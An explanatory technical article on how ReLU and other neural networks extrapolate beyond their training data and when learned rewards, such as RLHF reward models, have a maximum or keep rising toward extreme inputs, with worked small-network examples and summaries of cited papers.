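# Linear extrapolation in ReLU networks and where learned rewards reach their maximum

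## ReLU networks, learned rewards and the claim about their maxima

A ReLU network is a neural network whose only nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its output is a continuous piecewise-linear function of its input. With one input, the graph is made of straight segments that meet at kinks, and with two inputs it is made of flat facets that meet along creases. Because the pieces are convex and finite in number, a straight line that runs away from the training data eventually stays inside a single piece, where the output changes at a constant rate, which may be zero.

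This matters because engineers often treat a network's output as a score and search for the input that maximizes it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in training chat assistants, one network predicts which answers people will prefer, and further training pushes a language model towards answers that score well. A robot controller may likewise choose whichever action its network rates highest. A common argument holds that the highest score lies at infinity, or at the edge of the allowed inputs, because the score eventually becomes a straight line in every direction and straight lines usually rise or fall without limit.

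People ask about this largely because Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, remarked that an optimizer whose objective depends on only some of its variables will often set the others to extreme values. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book on AI risk, connects the remark to the linear programming theorem that a linear function over a convex polygon has a maximum at a corner. It adds that many practical problems are similar enough for the result to carry over. A ReLU network is a good test of whether it does, because the network is only piecewise linear, and a corner of one of its pieces can lie in the middle of the input set.

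### What a ReLU network computes

Each layer of a network takes the list of numbers g from the layer before it and computes Wg + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of offsets. Every layer except the last then applies relu to each entry of the result. A map of the form Wg + b is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, though people who write about neural networks usually call it linear.

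Each entry of an intermediate layer is a hidden unit, and a unit is active on a given input when the number that enters its relu is positive. For a fixed set of active units, each relu multiplies its input by one or zero, so the network computes an affine function of its input. The inputs that share one pattern of active units form a linear region. Each hidden unit imposes one linear inequality on the region, so the region is a polytope, a convex set with flat sides, which may be unbounded. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns.

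Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, give this description in full and note that it covers convolutional layers, residual and skip connections, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs where ReLU has none. It does not cover the smooth activation functions used in many language models. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a network using one of these, GELU, a rounded version of ReLU, diverged on both sides when measured. This is counterintuitive because a single GELU unit approaches a sloping line on one side and zero on the other, which would suggest that the network diverges on one side and flattens on the other.

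Two very small networks are enough to show most of what is at stake. Each has one input, two hidden units and one output:

A(x) = relu(x) − 1.5 relu(x − 2)

B(x) = relu(x) − 0.8 relu(x − 2)

For negative x, neither unit is active and both functions are zero. From 0 to 2, only the first unit is active and both functions rise with slope 1. Past 2, both units are active, so the slope of A becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the slope of B becomes 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Each network therefore has three linear regions, since the second unit is never active alone. A reaches its maximum of 2 at x = 2 and falls to −2 by x = 10. B has no maximum because it keeps rising past x = 2, reaching 3.6 at x = 10.

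Suppose that all the training data come from the interval between 0 and 2. A, which peaks at 2, and B, which has no maximum, agree at every point there. Any loss that depends only on their outputs on the data is therefore the same for both, however many examples there are and however clean the labels. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) starts from the same problem, that the network has no access to the true trend beyond the data range. The paper concludes that designers who learn from a fixed dataset should make the learned function level off or decline outside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex set that contains every training input. In this example, that means imposing something like A.

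### What the outputs stand for

A classifier produces one raw output per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.88, and raising the first logit to 20 brings that probability within about two billionths of 1.

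A value function predicts the total future reward from a given state, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. A Q-function does the same for a state and an action together, and a system can act by picking the action with the highest Q-value. Training uses regression, which moves the network's output towards a numerical target at each data point, so the data fix the function's level at those points. If rewards have an upper bound, so does the true value. For example, with rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, no state can be worth more than 100. But an affine output layer doesn't keep the network's prediction below 100 for states or actions outside the data.

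A reward model predicts how good an outcome or an answer is. For language models the usual design, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, is a language model with a small linear layer on top that turns the internal state at the last token into one number. People find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one, so the training data are mostly pairs in which someone preferred answer a to answer b. The link from pairs to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers a to b at p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as e^r, where the score r may be any real number, turns this probability into sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Maximizing the likelihood of the observed choices then means minimizing, over all pairs, the comparison loss:

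−log sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The loss depends only on the gap r(a) − r(b), so adding 1,000 to every score leaves it unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a stronger result. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. Raw scores of 7 on one question and 3 on another therefore don't show which answer is better. Even in the favourable case that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyses, with plenty of annotated comparisons, the learned reward converges to the true one only up to an additive constant.

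The loss also sets no upper limit on the gap. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.31 at 1 and 0.007 at 5, and it approaches zero without reaching it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that its gradient carries the factor 1 − sigmoid(gap). The gradient therefore shrinks as the gap grows, but it is never zero at a finite gap. If a reward model already orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further.

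In practice, annotator disagreement and short training limit the scores. If three out of four annotators prefer a to b, the loss for that pair is lowest at a gap of log 3, about 1.1, and rises if the gap widens. According to Lambert, the usual practice is to train for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Both effects act on the pairs that annotators compared. If annotators prefer x = 2 to x = 1, networks A and B both have a gap of 1 and a loss of 0.31, so neither disagreement nor short training affects which of the two networks training produces.

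Some reward models have a bounded output. An outcome reward model, which estimates the probability that a solution is correct, passes its logit through a sigmoid, so its score never exceeds 1. The sigmoid does not limit the logit itself.

### The claim in four premises

Spelled out, the argument that learned scores have their maxima at the extremes goes as follows.

1. The output of a ReLU network is finally linear along every ray, that is, along every half-line x + td that starts at a point x and runs in a direction d as t grows.
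2. In at least one direction the final rate of change, the asymptotic slope, is positive.
3. Training leaves such rising slopes close to the data, and not only at enormous distances.
4. The search for a high score can actually go there.

The conclusion drawn from these is that the maximum lies at infinity or on the edge of the input set.

"At infinity" means that the score grows without limit along some ray, so for any input, another one scores higher.

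Premise 1 holds for every ReLU network, but premise 2 does not. Network A, for example, has a slope of −0.5 to the right and 0 to the left, so it rises in neither direction. Premise 2 is more plausible for larger networks because there are more directions in which the function could rise. A line has two directions and a space of a thousand dimensions has infinitely many, and a single rising direction is enough to leave the function without a maximum. If the search could use every input, premises 1 and 2 would be enough to establish the claim.

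Premise 3 is needed because real searches cover a limited distance. Suppose A has one more hidden unit, so that the function becomes A(x) + 0.7 relu(x − 20). Its final slope is 0.2, the same as B's. But the score first falls to −7 at x = 20 and returns to 2 only at x = 65, so a search from 0 to 50 will still find the old peak at x = 2. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, stress that a finite number of linear regions implies that a network eventually becomes linear, but does not determine what it does just outside the data. In their experiments, trained networks became linear almost immediately. The linear part therefore starts close to the data, but this does not establish whether it slopes up or down.

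Whether premise 4 holds depends on the application. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem about classifiers needs an unbounded domain, whereas image pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Theoretical work on reward models often restricts inputs in the same way. For example, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the error of a ReLU reward network for states in the unit cube, which any ray soon leaves. A text prompt is a string of discrete tokens, so one can move along a ray only through the numerical vectors inside the model, not through the prompts themselves.

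Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion for a bounded input set also requires comparing the reward at the edge with any peak further in. A reward that rises toward the edge is higher there than at the points just short of it, but it exceeds an earlier peak only if the slope times the distance over which it rises is greater than the drop from that peak. In the example with the extra unit, the drop is 9 and the slope is 0.2, so the reward takes 45 units, from x = 20 to x = 65, to return to the height of the peak.

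### Bounded, how high, and where

People who argue about the maxima of learned rewards tend to conflate three questions: whether the function is bounded above (some number exceeds all its values), how high its maximum is, and where its maximizer (the input that gives the maximum) lies. A and B show how independent the answers can be.

| Function | Input set | Bounded above? | Highest value | Maximizer |
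|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all x | yes | 2 | x = 2 |
| B | all x | no | none | none |
| A | 0 to 10 | yes | 2 | x = 2 |
| B | 0 to 10 | yes | 3.6 | x = 10 |
| sigmoid(B) | all x | yes | none; approaches 1 | none |

Bounding a reward can leave it increasing toward extreme inputs. Restricting x to the range from 0 to 10 bounds B and gives it a modest maximum, but that maximum is still at the end of the range. Passing B through a sigmoid also bounds it, but the score still increases with x for all positive x, so the search continues toward larger values.

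The size of a reward means especially little when the reward was trained on comparisons, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt, or doubling them, doesn't change which answer scores highest. Whether a reward is alarmingly high or looks ordinary is therefore only weak evidence about whether the search has reached a strange answer. A maximizer at the edge is also not always a mistake. If people really do prefer more of x without limit, then B is accurate and A, which peaks in the middle of the range, has extrapolated wrongly.

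## The slope of a ReLU network along a ray

### Why every ray ends in one linear region

Premise 1 rests on the linear regions being convex and finite in number. A convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray changes region only a finite number of times and stays in the last one. Hein and colleagues prove this for rays that start at the origin, and the same argument works from any other starting point.

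For a network with one hidden layer, simple algebra gives the distance at which the last region begins. Such a network computes

f(x) = b₀ + Σ aᵢ relu(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the list of input weights of hidden unit i, bᵢ is its offset, usually called its bias, and aᵢ is its output weight. The dot product wᵢ·x multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Along the ray x + td, the number that enters relu in unit i is (wᵢ·x + bᵢ) + t(wᵢ·d), which is a straight line in t and crosses zero at most once, at

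tᵢ = −(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) / (wᵢ·d)

If tᵢ is negative, the crossing lies behind the starting point. If wᵢ·d is zero, the unit never switches. The ray enters its final region at the largest positive tᵢ. For network A, a ray that starts at 0 and moves right has tᵢ values of 0 and 2, so its final region begins at x = 2.

When the denominator is small, the last switch can be very far along the ray. Take a network with two inputs and a unit with weights (1, 0) and bias −2. Along the direction (1, 0) from the origin, this unit switches at a distance of 2. Along a unit-length direction whose first entry is only 0.01, it switches at 200. The network eventually becomes linear along every ray, but there may be no single distance beyond which it is linear along all of them. Xu and colleagues found that trained networks became linear almost immediately, which the geometry alone does not guarantee.

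A unit in a deeper layer can switch more than once, because its input already has kinks in it. For example, relu(relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 2) − 1) turns on at x = 1 and off again at x = 3. The ray argument still works, because it needs only a finite number of regions. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), the number of regions for a network with k inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units each grows no faster than a constant times n^(hk).

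### The asymptotic slope

On its final stretch, f(x + td) equals st plus a constant, where s is the asymptotic slope. Dividing by t and letting t grow leaves only s. The same calculation on the network's formula shows how s depends on the weights. For positive t, relu(tz) = t relu(z), so one can move the division inside each relu:

f(x + td)/t = b₀/t + Σ aᵢ relu(wᵢ·d + (wᵢ·x + bᵢ)/t)

Every term with t in its denominator goes to zero, which gives

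s = f0(d) = Σ aᵢ relu(wᵢ·d)

The function f0 is the original network with all its biases set to zero. In a network with any number of layers, f(x + td)/t is the output of the same network on the input d + x/t with every bias divided by t. As t grows, this input tends to d and the biases tend to zero, so the output tends to f0(d).

The final slope doesn't depend on the starting point x or the biases, so parallel rays end with the same slope. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) prove that along a ray from the origin, the output approaches a linear function of distance that depends only on the direction. One can find the slope in direction d by running the network once on d with the biases set to zero.

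f0(1) gives the slopes already found to the right, −0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, and f0(−1) gives the slope of 0 to the left for both. The bias of −2 doesn't affect these slopes, but it determines where A peaks. Changing the bias to −2,000 leaves A's slope to the right at −0.5 and moves its peak to x = 2,000, where the output is also 2,000.

Far from the training data, a ReLU network's output along a ray can rise without bound, fall without bound or level off, though people often describe it as simply growing without bound. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda trained networks with 512 hidden units on samples of x, tanh(x), sin(x) and x², and they summarize the result as ReLU diverging to plus or minus infinity. Their theorem also allows a zero slope, as A has on the left. The sign of the slope matters when looking for a maximum, because a search for high scores has no reason to move outward if the output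 falls to minus infinity in every direction.

### When a network has a maximum

If f0(d) is positive for at least one direction d, then Premise 2 holds and f has no maximum. Proving the converse requires knowing how much f can differ from f0.

Changing the input of a ReLU by bᵢ changes its output by at most |bᵢ|. With one hidden layer, f and f0 therefore differ by at most B = |b₀| + Σ|aᵢbᵢ|, however far the input is from the data. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) uses this bound to show that a network can output every real number if and only if f0 takes both positive and negative values. Deeper networks have a similar bound with a larger constant, since each layer multiplies the gap from the previous layer by at most a fixed factor and adds at most a fixed amount.

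If f0(d) is at most zero in every direction, then f never exceeds B. A ReLU network is therefore bounded above if and only if f0(d) ≤ 0 for every d.

A ReLU network f that is bounded above also attains its maximum. It has finitely many linear regions, each with finitely many flat sides, and f is affine on each region. Linear programming theory shows that an affine function with an upper bound on such a region reaches its highest value there. The maximum of f is the largest of these values. A ReLU network therefore can't behave like sigmoid(B), which approaches 1 without reaching it.

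The maximizer need not be unique or close to the data. The network relu(x) − relu(x − 1) reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 1 and stays there for every larger x, so a search could move right indefinitely without lowering the output. Maximizers can't extend indefinitely when f0 is strictly negative in every direction. If f0(d) ≤ −m for every d of length 1, with m positive, then f(x) is at most B − m|x|, while f(0) is at least −B. Every maximizer therefore lies within 2B/m of the origin, which can still be far away if the biases are large or the downward slopes are shallow.

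For one hidden layer, there is a more explicit version of the condition. Since relu(z) = (z + |z|)/2,

2 f0(d) = Σ aᵢ|wᵢ·d| + (Σ aᵢwᵢ)·d

Reversing the direction leaves the first sum unchanged and flips the sign of the second term. The larger of the slopes along d and −d is therefore half of

Σ aᵢ|wᵢ·d| + |(Σ aᵢwᵢ)·d|

and the network is bounded above exactly when this quantity is at most zero for every d. For A it is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so A passes. For B it is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so B fails.

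With two inputs, u and v, it is no longer enough to look along the axes. Consider the networks

C(u, v) = relu(u) + relu(v) − 1.5 relu(u − 2) − 1.5 relu(v − 2)

D(u, v) = relu(u) + relu(v) − 1.5 relu(u + v − 2)

Along either axis, with the other input at zero, both networks are identical to A. Their slopes in other directions differ.

| Direction | Asymptotic slope of C | Asymptotic slope of D |
|---|---|---|
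| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (−1, 0) or (0, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 1 |

C passes the test. For a direction (p, q), the quantity above is −0.5(|p| + |q|) + 0.5|p + q|, which is never positive because |p + q| is at most |p| + |q|. The maximum of C is 4, at (2, 2). D fails because the quantity is 2 for the direction (1, −1). Moving from the origin in that direction keeps u + v at zero, so the only unit with a negative output weight never becomes active, and D(10, −10) = 10. D eventually rises in about 40 per cent of directions, falls in 35 per cent and is flat in the remaining 25 per cent.

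Froese, Grillo and Skutella describe the same condition geometrically. relu(w·d) is the furthest that the segment from 0 to w reaches in direction d. Each hidden unit therefore gives a segment from 0 to its weight vector multiplied by the absolute value of its output weight. Adding the segments of the units with positive output weights, by taking every sum of one point from each segment, gives a shape called a zonotope. The units with negative output weights give a second zonotope in the same way. f0 is at most zero everywhere exactly when the positive zonotope lies inside the negative one. For C, the positive zonotope is a square of side 1 and the negative one is a square of side 1.5 with the same lower-left corner, so the condition holds. For D, the positive zonotope is the same square, but the negative one is only a line segment, which can't contain a square.

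The picture helps explain why premise 2 becomes more plausible with more inputs. If the units with positive output weights respond to k independent combinations of inputs, the units with negative output weights must also cover at least k dimensions.

Even C is only barely bounded. It is flat wherever u and v are both negative, and a small change in the weights can tilt part of that area. Replacing u − 2 in its third unit with u + 0.01v − 2 makes the slope in the direction (0.01, −1) equal to 0.01, and the maximum disappears. To keep its maximum under every sufficiently small change in the weights, a network needs a strictly negative slope in every direction. In each direction, at least one active unit must then have a negative output weight, so a network with k inputs needs at least k + 1 such units. A wide network can easily have that many, but their weights must also be large enough to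 outweigh the units with positive output weights.

Checking a proposed rising direction takes one run of the network, but finding one can be very hard. For one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a direction exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it in time polynomial in the network's size. For D, it's enough to check the six directions (±1, 0), (0, ±1) and ±(1, −1), because f0 is linear on each wedge between neighbouring ones. A network with m hidden units and k inputs can have up to about 2m^(k−1) such directions. For 100 units, that is 200 with two inputs and 2 × 10¹⁸ with ten.

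In the later work on deeper networks, Froese and colleagues find the maximum over a set with flat sides by listing every linear region and solving one linear program in each. They also prove that this kind of enumeration is essentially the best possible if the exponential time hypothesis (a standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve) is true. Engineers can often prove that a large network is unbounded, because they only need to find one rising direction. Proving that it is bounded requires checking every direction, which they usually can't do.

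### Positive slopes at random initialization

Output weights usually start as random draws from a distribution symmetric about zero, so a weight vector and its negative are equally likely. Negating the output weights negates the slope f0(d), so in any fixed direction d, a positive slope is exactly as likely as a negative one. The slope is zero only if no unit in the last hidden layer is active in that direction or if the units' contributions cancel. Both are very unlikely in a wide network, so the slope is positive about half the time.

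We can also estimate how often a network with one hidden layer and one input is bounded above. The units active far to the right have positive input weights, and those active far to the left have negative ones. No unit belongs to both groups, so if the output weights are independent, the slopes along the two rays have independent signs. The network is bounded above only if neither slope is positive, which happens about a quarter of the time. Adding inputs can't raise this probability, because the network must still be bounded above along the original line as well as in the new directions.

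The probabilities of one half and one quarter apply to an untrained network. Training changes the weights together in response to the same data, so the symmetry no longer holds. If a network has learned to fit x² on an interval around zero, negating its output weights gives a network that fits −x² equally well. Someone who knows which function the network learned has good reason to expect a particular sign for the slope, and would be wrong to put the chance of a rising slope at one half.

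### Other activation functions

Leaky ReLU also satisfies the rule that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The derivation of f0 and the condition for boundedness therefore also hold for leaky units. The slopes can change, however, because a leaky unit is never completely inactive. Suppose that A uses leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs. Its slope to the right is still −0.5, but to the left it becomes −0.01 + 0.015 = 0.005 per unit of distance, so the network no longer has a maximum. The old peak of 2 remains, and a search moving left has to go past x = −394 to find a higher value.

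GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its output stays within about 0.17 of relu(z), and the difference approaches zero as z goes to plus or minus infinity. A GELU network therefore stays within a constant of the ReLU network with the same weights and has the same asymptotic slopes. It is also bounded above under the same condition, but the proof that a ReLU network attains its maximum relies on affine pieces, so it doesn't apply to GELU networks. Ziyin and colleagues note that their theorem extends in the same way to Swish, a similar smooth function. The gated units in many language models multiply two signals together, so they need separate treatment.

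These slopes explain why the GELU network in *Exactness at Inference* diverged on both sides, even though each unit flattens on one side. The network had one hidden layer of 64 units and was trained on samples of x² between −3 and 3. A unit with a positive input weight wᵢ contributes a slope of aᵢwᵢ far to the right and nothing far to the left, while a unit with a negative input weight does the reverse. After training, 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. Their contributions added up to a slope of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, so the output rose in both directions away from zero. The output was about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, which matches these slopes, while the true value of x² at both points is 40,000.

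The experiment also covered 15 networks, with widths from 4 to 128 units and three random seeds. Fourteen had input weights of both signs and diverged on both sides. In the other, every input weight was positive after training, so the output on the left returned to a constant. This network also fitted the data worst among those of its width. These results are good evidence that a GELU network usually has a nonzero slope on each side, but much weaker evidence that the slopes tend to be positive, because x² itself rises in both directions. The same experiment with −x² would probably produce networks that fall on both sides.

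Tanh and sigmoid units flatten on both sides. With one hidden layer of tanh units, the output always stays between b₀ − Σ|aᵢ| and b₀ + Σ|aᵢ|, and it approaches a constant along any ray. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the output approaches a constant for any number of layers. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, add that tanh and sigmoid networks with one input approach their constants exponentially fast. Their detailed result is about x going to plus or minus infinity, although their informal summary places the convergence at the border of the training data. The rate depends on the weights. For instance, a unit that computes tanh(0.001x) is still close to a straight line at x = 100.

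Even when a function approaches a constant limit, its maximizer need not lie in the data. Like sigmoid(B), the function tanh(x) has no maximizer. In *Exactness at Inference*, a sigmoid network trained on x² between −3 and 3 levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, while the highest value in its training data was 9. The output stayed modest, but a search for the highest output would still have led outside the data.

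A radial basis unit computes exp(−γ|x − c|²), where c is a chosen centre and γ sets how quickly the output fades with distance from it. In the networks that Hein and colleagues analyse, each centre is a training point. Far from every centre, the outputs of all the units approach zero, and so does any weighted sum of them. If such a sum is positive anywhere, it reaches its maximum at a finite point.

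When all the output weights are positive, that point also lies inside the convex hull of the centres, because the gradient is zero at a maximum, which makes x a weighted average of the centres with positive weights. Negative output weights can push the maximizer outside the hull. For example, with a weight of 1 at centre 0 and −0.5 at centre 1, the peak lies slightly to the left of 0. Even then, the output returns to zero far from the centres, so it can't keep rising along a ray as B does.

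## What training leaves outside the data

Premise 3 requires the rising slopes of a trained network to start close to the data. Networks A and B fit the data between 0 and 2 equally well, so which one training produces depends on the random starting weights and on how gradient descent changes them.

### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose that gradient descent takes one small step on a training example x′ with target y′, using squared loss. The step changes each weight in proportion to how strongly it affects f(x′). The same weights also produce the output at every other input x, so f(x) changes too, by approximately

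−η (f(x′) − y′) k(x, x′)

Here η is the learning rate, and k(x, x′), the neural tangent kernel, is the sum over all weights of the derivative of f(x) times the derivative of f(x′). If k(x, x′) is large and positive, raising the output at x′ also raises it at x. If k(x, x′) is zero, the step leaves f(x) unchanged.

In an ordinary network, k changes as the weights change. In the limit of infinite width, with suitably scaled random starting weights and very small steps, k stays fixed throughout training. Researchers call this the kernel regime, and *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) describes a network in this regime as a regression on fixed features. Averaged over the random starting weights, training to convergence gives

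f(x) = Σ αⱼ k(x, xⱼ)

The sum runs over the training inputs, and the numbers αⱼ are those that make f match every training target. The average output outside the data therefore depends on the shape of k and on these numbers.

In a very wide network with one input, one hidden layer and no biases, k(x, x′) is proportional to xx′ when x and x′ have the same sign and is zero when they have opposite signs, because a unit without a bias is active on only one side of zero. If the only training example is f(1) = 3, the output becomes 3x for every positive x. For negative x, the formula gives zero, which is an average over random initializations. Training never changes the units that are active for negative x, so each network keeps its initial slope there, which is as likely to be positive as negative.

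### How soon the output becomes straight

The argument that every ray ends in one linear region works only for a finite number of hidden units. An infinitely wide network has units that switch at every distance, so a ray has no last region. Xu and colleagues prove a substitute (Theorem 1) for networks with one hidden layer trained with squared loss in the kernel regime. Along any direction from the origin, the local slope approaches a constant as distance grows, and it comes within ε of it at a distance of order 1/ε.

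The rate depends on where the units switch on or off. Along a direction v of length 1, a unit with weights w and bias b switches at t = −b/(w·v). If the weights and biases are initially drawn from the same normal distribution, the share of units that switch beyond distance t is arctan(1/t)/π, or roughly 0.32/t for large t. About 3 per cent of units switch beyond t = 10, and 0.3 per cent beyond t = 100. In the kernel regime, these switching points barely move during training, so fewer units can still change the slope as t grows.

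The theorem doesn't determine the sign of the slope, which depends on the training targets. The multiple of 1/ε also depends on the data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the output is already linear just past the last training example.

Xu and colleagues tested this on more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and training settings. Their networks had two or four layers with 64 to 512 units each, and they varied the learning rate, the batch size and how they set the starting weights. For each trained network they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded the output at about 100 points from the edge of the data out to ten times the data's range, and fitted a straight line. R-squared, the share of the variation that the line explains, was above 0.99 in more than 96 per cent of cases according to the paper's appendix, but in all cases according to its main text.

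This is strong evidence that the output is nearly straight over the whole stretch, but weaker evidence about its first part. If the output fell for the first 8 per cent of the stretch and then rose at the same rate for the rest, the R-squared would still be about 0.993, because the long rise dominates the fit. This test could therefore miss a peak or valley just outside the data.

### Which way the slope points

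The same networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, none of which is linear along rays from the origin. With suitable training settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along every such ray.

In practice, a trained ReLU network usually continues the trend at the edge of the data. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, typically saw this pattern when they trained ReLU networks with two layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic, using five random seeds for each. For a ReLU network trained on x² between −3 and 3, *Exactness at Inference* gives the output to the right of the data as approximately 6x − 9, the tangent at x = 3. At x = 6 this line gives 27, while the true value is 36.

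By the same pattern, a search for the maximum of a network trained on −x² would end near zero, in the middle of the data. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible when the score is still rising at the edge of the data. This can happen even if the true function has a modest maximum. The sine function never exceeds 1, but its slope at x = 6 is 0.96. If a network's training data end there and it continues that slope, it predicts about 3.6 at x = 10.

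More examples from the same interval don't correct this error. *Exactness at Inference* reports that a ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval that includes the kink at zero extrapolates with almost no error. But a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth doesn't reproduce the other forty-seven, because their corners lie outside the data. Likewise, if people prefer more of some quantity up to a point just beyond the training data and less after that, a reward model that continues the trend will keep assigning higher rewards past that point.

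### Linear functions and missing directions

A rising slope outside the data can also be correct. Xu and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that if the training inputs cover all directions, a very wide network with one hidden layer recovers a linear function everywhere as the number of training examples grows. Covering all directions means that every ray from the origin passes through the region the inputs come from, as it does when that region is a cube or a sphere around the origin. If the true reward is linear and not constant, such a network correctly has its maximum at infinity, or on the edge of the input set if that set is bounded.

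A companion lemma proves that exact recovery in d dimensions is possible with only 2d examples, if they consist of d perpendicular inputs and their negatives. The network without biases shows why the negatives are necessary. There, f(1) = 3 determines the output only for positive inputs, and adding f(−1) = −3 determines it for negative inputs. Xu and colleagues checked the lemma by computing the kernel solution on 100 randomly rotated training sets of this kind, and the test error was zero to machine precision.

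They also trained ordinary networks on 10,000 examples of linear functions with 1, 2 or 32 inputs. The training inputs ranged up to 5 or 10 in size and the test inputs up to 20 or 50. Errors stayed small when the training data covered all directions. When they held the first input at 0.1, or restricted some or all of the inputs to only positive or only negative values, the errors were much larger and the networks often failed to extrapolate, even though the target was still linear.

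### An input that never varies

The runs with the first input held at 0.1 represent a common situation. A reward may depend on dozens of measurements, some of which never changed during data collection. Russell's remark concerns a similar case, where the objective depends on only some of the variables, but a learned objective usually depends on the others to some extent too.

Let u be an input that equals c in every training example, and let x hold the other inputs. Hidden unit i in the first layer computes relu(wᵢ·x + vᵢu + bᵢ). Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the bias bᵢ. Since u multiplies vᵢ and always equals c, the derivative with respect to vᵢ is cgᵢ. This is true at every step, so over the whole of training with plain gradient descent

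change in vᵢ = c × change in bᵢ

The relation concerns only the first layer, so it holds for any network width or depth and any loss that depends on the outputs.

If c = 0, every vᵢ keeps its random starting value. Reversing the signs of all these weights at the start would produce the same outputs on the training data but the opposite slope in u. The slope in u at the data is therefore arbitrary and equally likely to be positive or negative. Whenever it isn't zero, a search that can move u both ways can find a higher score just off the data, by increasing u if the slope is positive or decreasing u if it is negative. People often subtract the mean from each input before training, which makes c = 0 for every constant input.

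Further out along u, some units switch, and the slope can change sign. For one hidden layer, the asymptotic slopes in the two directions are Σ aᵢ relu(vᵢ) and Σ aᵢ relu(−vᵢ), where aᵢ are the trained output weights. If the vᵢ came from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, both slopes would average about 0.4σ Σ aᵢ. Suppose σ = 1 and there are 100 units, 60 with output weights of 0.1 and 40 with output weights of −0.1. The average slope is then 0.8, and each slope has about a 9 in 10 chance of being positive. If the output weights have a negative sum, the output will more often fall in both directions.

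When c isn't zero, the weights on u change along with the biases. For example, suppose that v and b start at zero in the affine function f = wx + vu + b, and that the target output is 3 when x = 0. With c = 2, training keeps v = 2b and has to reach 2v + b = 3, which gives b = 0.6 and v = 1.2. The function then rises by 1.2 for each unit of u, although the data contain no information about the effect of u. If the target were −3, the slope would be −1.2.

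For other values of c, the slope is 3c/(1 + c²). It peaks at 1.5 when c = 1 and drops to about 0.3 at both c = 0.1 and c = 10. The slope also depends on the optimizer. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, rescales the gradient of each weight to a similar size, so v and b move by nearly equal amounts for any positive c. With c = 0.1, Adam gives a slope of about 2.7 instead of 0.3.

This calculation also helps explain the failures at 0.1. Suppose the true function is linear with a slope of 10 in u. Holding u at 0.1 then adds a constant of 1 to every target. An affine function trained from zero by plain gradient descent fits almost all of that constant with its bias, so it learns a slope of only 0.1 in u.

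If the score is affine, v and b cancel out of the score difference between two answers with the same u. A comparison loss depends only on this difference, so v and b keep their starting values whatever c is. In a network with hidden units, some units may be active for one answer and inactive for the other. The biases of those units can change during training, so the slope in u can change too.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show how large the slopes can be when c = 0. They study networks with one hidden layer of m units and d inputs, with a standard random start, and train only the hidden layer. The training data don't vary at all in ℓ of the d directions. At a point where k units are active, the steepest slope in the unvarying directions is, with high probability, at least

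√(kℓ / (2md))

If half the units are active and half the directions are missing, the bound is 0.35 per unit of distance. It doesn't shrink with more training examples, and moving along the steepest slope raises the output from the first step. Real data rarely have directions with exactly zero variation, but many directions have very little. Melamed and colleagues find that 86 directions account for 90 per cent of the variance in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each.

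Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. When c = 0, changing vᵢ has no effect on the training outputs, so the penalty gradually removes these slopes with no opposing gradient from the data. Melamed and colleagues show that a strong enough penalty, or smaller starting weights, makes the network less sensitive to changes along the unvarying directions.

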